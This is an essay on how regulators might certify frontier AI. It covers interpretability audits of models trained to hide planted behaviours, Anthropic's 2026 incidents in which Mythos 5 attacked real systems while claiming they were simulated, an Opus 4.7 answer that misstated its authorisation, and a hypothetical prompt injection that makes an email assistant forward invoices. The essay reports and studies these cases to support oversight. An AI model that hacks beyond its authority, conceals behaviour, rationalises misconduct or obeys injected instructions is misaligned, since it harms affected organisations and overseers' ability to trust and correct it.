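Researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For example, one version always flatters the user, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. By a generous standard, a run counted as a success if any of the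 ten guesses was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's activations. With this tool, a second model writes many opening passages, and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it learned to hide its secret. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, were also black-box.

White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker concealment, and they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points where the concealment was stronger. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

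Extra information from inside a model can make an investigator less successful. One white-box tool alters the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. Models altered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3% as it followed up the false confessions. In another case, the autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a real clue, because the model had been trained to cheat on programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed it.

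Autoencoders did help with one of the behaviours, scepticism towards AI regulation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But the investigator found it in 15 runs with a black-box tool that forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words.

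This does not show that auditors can do without the weights. The investigator was a fairly small model, and a better one might make better use of the same clues. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. In another exercise, an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. This method would suit an auditor deciding whether an update invalidates a certificate, since the developer has both versions.

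However, the benchmark may overstate how well white-box tools work. Planting one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of the model, but an unwanted behaviour that develops over months of ordinary training may leave no clear trace. For the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on simply chatting with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Developers can give auditors some valuable access with little effort. Auditors can use the best tools in the benchmark without seeing any weights, as long as the developer lets them write the opening words of the model's replies and turn off the chat format. Public products often don't allow this, so a regulator should ask for it even in a short audit.

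### Words a model is disposed to say

Sparse autoencoders produce features that somebody then has to name. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method that produces words directly. The method identifies which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

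Take the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to them will slightly change the activations at the final layer, both at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

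The researchers call their method the Jacobian lens. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading. Because $J_\ell$ is averaged across prompts, it leaves out effects peculiar to one prompt and captures the model's general disposition to say a word.

The researchers say these representations work somewhat like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information available for speech and deliberate reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

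Some of the readings are what an auditor would hope for. In a model trained to please biased reward models, the lens gave the words "reward" and "bias". In a model disposed to write malicious code, it gave "secretly" and "trick". During alignment tests, it sometimes gave "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before.

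The experiment with "fake" and "fictional" is the most valuable of these for a certifier, because weakening a model's recognition of a test should make a pass more informative. If the edited model behaves badly, the certifier would need to rule out that the editing itself caused behavior the model would otherwise never show. Removing unrelated representations of similar strength would help check this, as would running the same procedure on a model that everyone has good reason to trust.

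A reading also conveys much less than a statement does. The word "trick" might well appear when a model is helping a user spot a fraudulent email, so it isn't enough to show that the model is deceiving anyone. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the workspace, so an unwanted habit that needs no deliberate reasoning might never show up there.

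Developers can also change the readings through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case they evidently had some effect on behaviour. But an auditor who sees "honest" in a reading should find out whether the developer's training would have put it there.

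### What the activations showed in the Claude incidents

The incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 were a harder test, because nobody had planted the behaviour. The main question was whether Mythos 5 internally doubted its written claim that the internet it was attacking was a simulation. Anthropic used two tools. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of English meant to describe it. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

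In sentences that called the environment simulated, the template lens found signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The NLA results were consistent with this. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's description indicated that something was real, although the model had written nothing nearby to suggest it. For instance, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, the NLA text described a real one that had loaded.

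Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive by themselves. NLA descriptions can be made up, the template lens only scores single words, and small choices in setting up either tool can affect the result. Signs of doubt were also only about 1.4 times as common in the suspicious sentences as in the control text, so one such sign should hardly change an auditor's mind. To interpret the 19%, an auditor would need to know how often an NLA gives the same description when a model is in a simulation and says so. The word "real" in a description may sometimes mean only that a page loaded properly.

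Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to questions about its conduct, and found stable ones in 103 of 2,430 answers, or about 4%. According to some NLA descriptions, the model was "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions may only summarise the text the model was writing, which argued that its surroundings were simulated.

The internal research model allowed a better comparison. In 210 answers, it said it would not attack a real target but then carried on, and ten of these answers contained a stable sign of rationalisation. Anthropic found no reliable sign of rationalisation in the answers where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. Those answers are the right sort of control, but ten answers with the sign are too few to support a strong conclusion.

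The activation evidence belonged in the investigation because it agreed with the experiments in which researchers edited what the models saw. A regulator could not reasonably have refused a certificate based on that evidence alone, and a developer could not have cleared its model by reporting that the same tools had found nothing.

### The chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers. Anthropic says that in practice its investigators trust this text, and the model's answers to follow-up questions, more than their interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience interpreting what models write. This is a little surprising, since Anthropic had just withdrawn an explanation based on what its models wrote, but it shows how immature the interpretability tools are.

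Anthropic's follow-up questions show that an auditor has to handle such testimony carefully. Researchers cut the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers soon after it had committed to publishing the malicious package, but almost never by the time it published the package. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question was described as a private note that no operator would read (27% compared with 13%).

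The wording of a question mattered just as much for Opus 4.7. When asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given the authorisation, it always answered that it had none. An auditor who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model had honestly misunderstood what it was authorised to do.

Reasoning text can still be very useful. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. The auditor's success with black-box tools correlated closely (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning mentioned using the bias. Black-box auditing therefore seems to work best on models that write down what they are doing, so success on those models is weak evidence that it will work on others.

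That dependence is a problem for any certificate that has to last. OpenAI reported in 2026 that monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, had declined. Training can plausibly cause this, since a developer that rewards innocent-looking reasoning may get it without any change in the model's behaviour. An auditor should therefore ask whether any reward during training depended on what the reasoning said, and repeat some checks with the reasoning removed, neither of which requires access to the weights.

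### How reliable a diagnosis would have to be

Amodei bet in 2025 that interpretability would be able to diagnose models' problems reliably within five to ten years. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that it can reliably find deception, though he thinks it is worth having as one of several safeguards. They disagree more about how much anyone will be able to rely on a test that finds no problems than about whether the tools are useful.

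Suppose again that a certifier starts 80% confident that a model is safe, and uses a tool that never flags a safe model as unsafe. If the tool detects 95% of unsafe models, then by Bayes' rule a clean result raises the certifier's confidence to about 99%. If it detects 22%, roughly the average success rate for the hardest models in *AuditBench*, a clean result raises confidence only to about 84%, so the certifier would be relying almost entirely on their original opinion. The second tool would still be worth using, because the developer can fix each problem it finds.

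For certificates issued in the near future, the results so far support Nanda's view. They don't refute Amodei, whose bet won't be settled for years. A regulator could prepare for either outcome by testing interpretability tools on models with planted faults before accepting the tools' results, and publishing how many faults each tool missed.

### Examining the people who build the model

An auditor who can't explain a model from its weights can at least check whether the developer's staff understand their own work. Nobody can assume they do as AI writes more of the code at frontier companies. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would test this directly.

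An independent auditor who works inside the company for months picks a piece of work, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. The people responsible get short notice, to limit cramming, and then answer questions for up to about ninety minutes, much like a thesis defense. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer for them. For each important part, at least one person must be familiar with the results and able to explain how the part works, why they built it that way and how they went about it.

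If the contributors failed, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the work, including use by its own staff, until they showed that they understood it. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything. The contributors could appeal, and the proposal forbids punishing individuals, because people who fear for their jobs will rehearse their answers.

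The auditor can examine only a sample. If 25% of cases are failures, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the rate is 5%, the auditor needs 90 audits, each of which takes a ninety-minute meeting. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some cases by warning signs, such as large changes that no human reviewed.

Some evidence suggests that human reviewers are paying less attention. In a large sample of open-source AI projects, they made less than half as many comments per thousand lines of code in June 2026 as in early 2024. For code with traces of AI use, the rate had fallen to 36% of the earlier level. But public projects may differ from frontier companies, and a drop in comments is only indirect evidence of a drop in understanding.

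Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. Grading one is bound to involve judgement, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a trial in which a company that fails would not have to stop anything.

A comprehension audit might miss a mistake like Anthropic's decision to leave some exercises about respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training. The staff could apparently have explained that decision well, since Anthropic had some weak evidence at the time that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The audit is more likely to catch a team that cannot explain a change to its training recipe because an AI agent made the change and nobody read the result.

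## The argument that regulators must first establish what the system is

Test scores, replayed incidents and activation readings all leave a certifier with the problem of getting from what a system did under examination to what it will do afterwards. Some people think the certifier shouldn't attempt this yet. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A certificate makes a claim about how a system will behave in conditions nobody has tested.
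2. Nobody should make such a claim without good reason to extend the test results to those conditions.
3. Only knowledge of what the system is can supply that reason.
4. Nobody has that knowledge of frontier AI.
5. So regulators must not certify frontier AI until somebody has it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only addresses whether regulators should certify a model. Its effect on releases depends on whether a certificate is required. If it isn't, a regulator who accepts the argument will stop certifying models, and companies will release them anyway. Where release does require a certificate, accepting the argument amounts to banning release. People can therefore agree on every premise and still want opposite policies.

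"What the system is" can mean the causal mechanism that produces the system's behaviour, its legal category (product, service or agent), or the object the certificate names (a set of weights, a deployment configuration or a company). Premises 3 and 4 are much more plausible on some of these readings than on others.

### Who holds each version

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the best-known defender of the mechanism version of this argument. CNN (2023) reported his view that nobody can tell whether large language models are safe, because nobody truly understands how they work or knows whether they have goals of their own. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he told the US Senate that the models' internals can be examined but are "largely impossible to understand".

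Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, apply this to regulation. Regulators of older technologies could compare a design with a rule, because an engineer had specified the design. The behaviour of a deep-learning system emerges from training, so they argue that nobody can directly analyse, specify or audit it against regulations. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Judge and colleagues call this behaviour not "legible (yet)" in a system's code and parameters. The "yet" makes their premise 4 a statement about current science.

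*When Code Isn't Law* (2024), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes a proposal that accepts something close to the first four premises but does not conclude that regulators should stand back. The proposal would keep the kind of expert agency that works for aviation and nuclear power. The agency would need licensing, compulsory disclosure of training data, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a specification) and the power to intervene quickly. It would contain the risks of today's opaque models while researchers look for designs that can be proved safe.

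*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Russell and others, sets out what such a proof would require. Engineers would need a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would produce a proof, which others could check, that the system meets the specification relative to that world model. This could remove much of the need to extrapolate from tests. It might not even require a full explanation of the AI's internals, if the verifier could check each plan before the system acted on it. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and nobody has an accurate mathematical model of, say, how a stranger will react to an email.

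The legal-category version comes from an older debate. Kaminski (2023) writes in *The Developing Law of AI* that early discussion of AI law concentrated on what should happen when an AI system replaces a human driver, doctor or judge. Bathaee addresses a related difficulty in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. Courts often ask what somebody intended and what caused a harm, and an opaque system makes both questions hard to answer. He proposes a sliding scale based on how closely people supervise the system and how transparent it is.

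Lawmakers have mostly gone ahead without settling such questions. Kaminski describes a turn to risk regulation, in which duties depend on the harm a system might do. Lerch notes in *All Agents Created Equal?* that commentators have called the EU's AI Act "technically neutral" because it names machine learning alongside approaches based on logic and stored knowledge. In 2022, the European Commission also proposed defining software as a product in product liability law, a step Lerch considers unspectacular.

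None of these writers claims that certification must wait for a legal category, and there seems to be little reason it should. The category affects who pays for harm and which court hears the case. If a judge reclassified an email assistant from a product to an agent, the ruling would not change how often it sends emails to the wrong person.

The object version has more support. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that approval regulation depends on an identifiable unit. Under such regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A drug regulator approves a molecule and can pool evidence from thousands of patients who took it. With AI, fine-tuning or new surrounding software can change the risk, and nobody has settled when a modified system counts as a new one. A conference paper, *The ‘AI problem’*, makes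 the same point about software in general. Engineers can alter an approved system with a few lines of code, whereas hardware changes are cumbersome and easy to see.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn readers not to treat their analysis as proof that approval regulation is impossible. They think the conditions for it may not exist yet, but that policy could help create them.

### One model, first drafting emails and then sending them

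A hypothetical case shows how much depends on what counts as the system. A company uses a model to draft replies to customers, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. One draft in 200 contains a serious mistake, such as another customer's account details, and employees catch nine out of ten. If the company handles 2,000 emails a day, about one a day goes out with a serious mistake. A regulator reviews the tests and certifies the system.

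The company then lets the model send its replies itself. Its weights and the words it writes are the same, but ten serious mistakes now go out each day. New kinds of failure also become possible. Someone posing as a customer might hide an instruction in a message telling the assistant to forward the last ten invoices. An employee would probably have noticed the strange draft and deleted it, but now the assistant sends the invoices.

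This arrangement is ten times as risky, but a certificate for the weights would still apply to it. Permission to send is part of the deployment configuration, so a certificate for that configuration would not apply. Even with a complete explanation of how the weights produce each word, the regulator would not know whether anybody reads the drafts.

Now suppose that the employees keep checking drafts, but the developer updates the model. The weights have changed, so a certificate that names either the weights or the configuration lapses, even if the new version is better. The regulator can ask for a comparison of the two versions on the same kind of work. The examiner would need about 3,700 drafts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of serious mistakes had doubled from 0.5% to 1% (using a one-sided test at the 5% level). That is practical for emails, but the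 comparison would take far more work for long, unsupervised tasks, and it would be infeasible for detecting a rise from one in a million to two in a million.

| What the certificate names | When the model starts sending emails | When the developer updates the model |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Still valid, though ten times as many mistakes go out | Lapses, however small the change |
| The deployment configuration | Lapses | Lapses, unless the regulator agreed in advance to changes of that kind |
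| The company | Still valid | Still valid, however the new model behaves |

The configuration is the best of these objects to certify for people who will rely on the system. The certificate should still identify the weights, so that an inspector can confirm the company is running the model the examiner tested. It should also list the changes the company may make without a new examination, or every small update will invalidate the certificate.

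Models with openly published weights are harder to fit into this scheme, because anybody can download them and choose their own configuration. In 2023 Russell wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and contain code that would let a regulator shut it down. Users who can remove a model's safeguards could presumably remove that code too. A certifier could make a useful claim about such a model only by testing what it can do when a malicious user has removed its safeguards and attached good tools.

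### Regulating the company

A law can also apply to the company, so lawmakers don't have to define the model first. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to developers that, for example, spend more than a set amount each year on AI research. It estimates that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

Their case rests partly on a shortcoming of the alternative. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a preview of o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which performed better when given more computing power to work out an answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it outperformed many frontier models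 in mathematics and coding.

Counting the operations is also difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power used to generate artificial training data, or used in a failed training run that engineers restarted from an earlier point. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers the next model, which uses that design and needs less computing power. Amodei's June 2026 proposal, which Goel summarises in *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI regulated like aviation and pharma*, also has a computing threshold and would raise the same questions.

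Rules for companies can cover matters that are not properties of any model, such as whether an insider could sabotage a safety system. They can also apply before a model is released. Bodkin and colleagues point out that rules tied to public deployment miss models that companies use only internally, and that such models were involved in recent incidents.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason to look at the company. He argues that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, including how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic has an interest in regulators giving weight to a developer's care. But Anthropic left some exercises about respecting boundaries out of Mythos 5's training and now calls that a mistake, which suggests Amodei is right about how much such choices matter.

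A spending threshold could still miss a small laboratory with an efficient method, or a customer that gives a large company's model dangerous permissions. Carpenter and Ezell note that the firms deploying a model may add their own safeguards but lack the developer's expertise and private information about it. Once the law covers a company, somebody must also decide what the company has to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave those requirements open and accept that some might concern the properties of models. Their proposal shows that regulation can start before anybody agrees on what a model is, but a hospital choosing an assistant would still want information about the assistant itself.

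### Extrapolating without the mechanism

Premise 1 holds for any useful certificate, since even next week's emails are untested. But the certifier can decide how broad the certificate's claim is. A certificate for the email assistant might cover only replies to addresses already on file, with no attachments and no more than 50 an hour. Ordinary software can enforce those limits, and an auditor can read its code. The limits keep the system out of many untested conditions, so the certifier needs to understand the limits more than it needs to understand the model.

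Within those limits, statistics can justify some extrapolation without a theory of the mechanism. Suppose an examiner picks 3,000 drafts at random from last month's real work and finds 15 serious mistakes. The rate for the whole month was then probably between about 0.3% and 0.8% (95% confidence). This inference depends on the random selection, and it would be just as good if clerks had written the drafts or if the mistakes came in clusters. Sampling past work also largely deals with evaluation awareness, because nothing distinguished the chosen drafts from the others when the model wrote them.

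The method needs a period of real use in which mistakes are tolerable, so it can't settle whether to release a model in the first place. Its results also hold for next month only if the work stays similar.

Carpenter and Ezell give the strongest reply in support of premise 3. People who test drugs usually know which harms to look for and how to count them. Examiners of frontier AI may be unable to assign probabilities to the possible harms, a problem known as Knightian uncertainty, or even to list them. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but did not test a severe enough fall in house prices. Similarly, an examiner who counts misdirected emails will learn nothing about a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of, however many drafts they read.

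Knowing the mechanism could help in those cases. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts a model that hacks a company because it believes it is in a simulation with one that hacks knowing what it is doing. The act may be the same, but an examiner would expect the two models to behave differently in future. The article uses an Anthropic model as its example of the mistaken one. Anthropic had already withdrawn that explanation of the model's behaviour, but the general point is sound.

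An examiner can sometimes tell such cases apart without reading the internals, though, as Anthropic did when it edited the evidence that Mythos 5 saw. Researchers learned about what drives the behaviour from that experiment, and it justified a prediction about other situations. But they knew what to vary only because an incident had already happened.

### How much knowledge is enough

The argument works only if premises 3 and 4 refer to the same knowledge. If they mean a complete account of the mechanism, premise 4 is true but premise 3 is false, because a certifier can estimate the email assistant's error rate without such an account. If they mean enough knowledge to support the claim on the certificate, premise 3 is almost trivially true, but premise 4 is false for some claims. The argument is persuasive mainly when a reader takes premise 3 to mean enough knowledge to support the claim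 and premise 4 to mean a complete account.

A complete account of the system may not be available. *On AI "Black Boxes"*, an essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats neural networks as emergent orders, which arise from a long search for what works rather than from a plan. It calls such orders almost always inscrutable and links this to computational irreducibility, meaning that no calculation shorter than running the system can predict what it will do. If this were true of frontier models, someone who knew what every weight does would still have to run the model to find out how it behaves.

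This is probably too pessimistic as a general claim, since OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' output to a single training reward. Still, anyone who would delay certification until there is a full explanation should give some reason to expect one. Russell's answer is to rebuild AI on a different foundation so that people can be sure of controlling it, according to CNN. That would satisfy the version of the argument that requires understanding the mechanism, but it would not help a regulator who has to decide on an application for a current model.

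The argument also assumes that regulators will learn what the system is while they wait. Ball and Ramakrishnan hold that the main task of frontier regulation at present is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks by making them visible to the public and policymakers. Carpenter and Ezell describe something similar in medicine, where testing rules developed together with pharmacology and statistics over many decades. On this view, compulsory tests and incident reports are among the ways people find out what these systems are.

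Bodkin and colleagues report that American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 revision of their guidance on managing the risks of models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion does not ban banks from using such systems, but it means that the established guidance for checking models does not apply to some of the models that are hardest to check. Supervisors presumably also lose a chance to learn how these models fail.

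Defenders of waiting can reply that learning from experience is a poor plan if the first serious failure is irreversible. Carpenter and Ezell concede this about the most catastrophic risks. Developers may also promise to gather the missing evidence later and then fail to. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, in which companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research after five years. If a regulator certifies a model partly to learn from its use, the certificate should expire unless the evidence arrives.

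### Who bears the burden of ignorance

Russell treats developers' lack of understanding as a reason to refuse release. In his 2023 statement, he argued that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. The New World reports that he made the same demand after saying that developers "haven't the faintest idea" how their systems work.

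When Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, Russell compared this to approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports that he wanted a barrier that a company could pass only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties. He considers it acceptable for certification to take more than a year, according to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), which reported on his article in The Guardian.

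There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer. The developer chose a training method that produces opaque systems, holds the records and will make money from the release. It is also the only party that can supply much of the missing evidence, and the burden gives it a reason to do so. Russell's proposed penalties would strengthen that incentive. Fortune (2023) reported that if a system crossed a red line, he wanted regulators to take it off the market and fine its developer 10% of annual revenue.

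Russell's view of how much developers must prove is harder to defend than his view that they bear the burden of proof. He concedes that "safe" is too vague to be a requirement, so he asks at a minimum for proof that a system will not do certain things, such as copy itself, break into other computers or defame real people. Nobody can currently prove that a large language model will never defame anyone, so this standard, taken literally, would remove every chatbot from the market. Russell expects the rules to push developers to research predictable systems, and perhaps they would, but a regulator can accept that developers bear the burden and still set a standard that some of them can meet.

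The standard could depend on what the system can do as configured. For the assistant that drafts emails, a random sample of its work would be enough. For the one that sends them, the regulator might add enforced limits and tests with hostile messages. An agent that can run its own code on the open internet would need evidence about rare and deliberate misconduct, and no developer has that evidence yet. For that agent, the mechanism version of the argument is largely right, and the developer should wait until it has the evidence.

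prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, draws the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. The pseudonymous writer, a chartered engineer, fears that rules about speculative harms will protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that people need in order to understand the risks. Regulators should watch closely, intervene quickly and let the rules develop from evidence. This is a fair warning about harms that nobody has observed. But the essay accepts preventive engineering where a failure has a credible technical basis, and after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026, unauthorised hacking by agents meets that test.

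A failed test also counts against a developer even if nobody can explain the failure. In February 2026 Russell described such failures as warning signals that should lead governments to act, according to The Straits Times' *AI triggering ‘flashing warning signals’, researcher says*. A developer cannot fairly dismiss a failure on the grounds that nobody knows what it means, because the same ignorance would make a pass even harder to rely on.

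The version about the object holds up best of the three. It applies to every certificate, including one for a simple email assistant, and a regulator can act on it without waiting for scientific advances. The applicant has to state which weights, tools, permissions and safeguards the certificate would cover, and which changes would end it. If the applicant can't do that, the regulator should reject the application before commissioning any tests.

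## Certifying drugs, aircraft and people without full knowledge of mechanism

Regulators in other fields often approve things that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism is unknown, airlines rely on software that nobody could test for long enough to prove it reliable, and examiners license pilots without knowing how their brains work. In each example something else makes up for the missing knowledge, and the case for certifying frontier AI depends on whether that substitute is available for AI.

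### Lithium and the randomised trial

Doctors have treated mania with lithium since 1949, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for that use in 1970. Researchers have several theories about how it steadies mood but haven't agreed on one. Under US law, a company must submit adequate tests of its drug's safety. Since 1962 it has also had to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. A theory of the mechanism can help the company choose doses or anticipate side effects, but the FDA can approve the drug without one.

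A randomised trial makes this possible. Let $Y(1)$ be how a patient would fare on lithium and $Y(0)$ how the same patient would fare on a placebo. Nobody can observe both. But if chance decides who gets which, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. Therefore

$$E[Y \mid \text{lithium}] - E[Y \mid \text{placebo}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

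The trial measures the left side, and the right side is the drug's average effect. Neither side refers to what lithium does in the brain.

This result covers patients like those in the trial, at the doses they took. Doctors can extend it to next year's patients largely because the lithium in their tablets will be chemically the same as in the trial, and inspectors can check that the factory puts the right amount in each one.

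Lithium's safety depends heavily on the dose. Doctors usually aim for a blood concentration between about 0.6 and 1.2 millimoles per litre, and poisoning becomes more likely above 1.5. In the 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt, and several people died because nobody was controlling how much they ate. Lithium is now an approved medicine because doctors limit the dose, test patients' blood, and check their kidneys and thyroid. The FDA approved the drug for use with these controls, which in AI terms is a deployment configuration.

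Trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the 3/n bound still allows a rate of one in 1,000. Even a true rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 cases among a million patients. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after approval, and it can order more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. The FDA also knows to check for liver damage. Carpenter and Ezell point out that many drugs place heavy demands on the liver, so researchers have developed standard measurements and statistics for such damage.

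### Hinton's call for a drug-style authority

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made modern neural networks possible, wants AI companies to go through a similar process. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports that he told The Guardian, in an interview published on November 3, 2026, that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. On a podcast earlier that autumn, he put the cost of convincing the FDA about a new drug at about $1 billion and called such a process "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

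Press reports differ on whether he means a federal agency (Tom's Guide) or an international authority (Libnanews). Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports that he supports a plan, backed by Finland's president and 32 other countries, for compulsory testing, independent evaluation and common standards for the most advanced models.

Hinton's standard requires statistics but does not require companies to explain their models. His own example, thalidomide, supports him. A West German company sold the drug as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey held up the application because she thought the evidence of safety was too weak. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with tight restrictions on who could prescribe it and compulsory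 pregnancy tests. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010, so the FDA made both decisions without knowing the mechanism.

Statistical evidence would work well for some effects of AI. A regulator could choose at random which clinics get an AI assistant and count the wrong diagnoses. But Hinton is more worried about an AI-enabled attack on the power supply or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. No trial could count enough of these events to estimate a rate, so his standard is weakest for them.

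"More good than harm" is also harder to judge for a general-purpose model than for a drug. With most drugs, the same patient bears the risk and may benefit. But a programmer may gain from an AI agent that damages a hospital on another continent, and clinical statistics provide no way to weigh that gain against the damage. Libnanews adds that a favourable finding covers only the uses and conditions that the examiner looked at.

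The trial equation also assumes that treating one patient doesn't change what happens to another. This is roughly true of lithium. But suppose half the companies in a trial use an agent, and it publishes a malicious software package, as Mythos 5 did during a test. If companies in the control group install the package, they are harmed too, and the comparison between the groups understates the harm. Vaccine researchers usually handle such spillovers by randomising whole towns, but companies all share one internet and can't be separated that way.

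Timing is another problem, because an AI model can do harm before release, whereas a failed drug mostly goes unused. A check at release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The drug system is a better model for AI than Hinton's summary of it suggests, because a company needs the FDA's permission before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The FDA therefore knows which trials are under way, while an AI developer can run a test 50 times in private and submit the best result. A close copy of the drug system would require developers to register their tests in advance and get permission before staff give a new model wide access to company systems.

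The analyst Alan Al-Qareh objects to an FDA for AI on commercial grounds in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل هي فكرة قابلة للتطبيق؟*. He says that a drug takes ten years to reach patients while an AI model is out of date in six months, and that only the largest companies could afford a $1 billion process. He would make developers buy insurance from independent firms that assess their models, with strict penalties for violations.

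The ten years are a poor guide to how long certifying AI would take. Carpenter and Ezell note that the main cost of approval comes from experiments, and much of the time is spent waiting for human bodies to respond. Software failures usually appear sooner than a drug's harm to the body. Still, Al-Qareh has a point, since even Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial was too slow to keep up with new models. Insurance doesn't avoid the difficulty, because insurers would need the same evidence to set a price.

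An approval system might influence AI companies more than it does drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell argue that even a profitable drug company behaves well in front of the regulator because its future profits depend on approval of its next products. A developer that releases a model every few months would need its next approval much sooner than a drug company would.

### Three billion hours

Engineers know far more about an aircraft's software than anyone knows about lithium, since they wrote it. They still can't test it for long enough. By convention, a failure that could destroy an airliner must be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. If the failure rate is constant, the 3/n bound works for hours as well as for runs, and the length of test needed for 95% confidence is

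$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \times 10^9 \text{ hours}$$

That is three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous running on one machine. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to fly that many hours.

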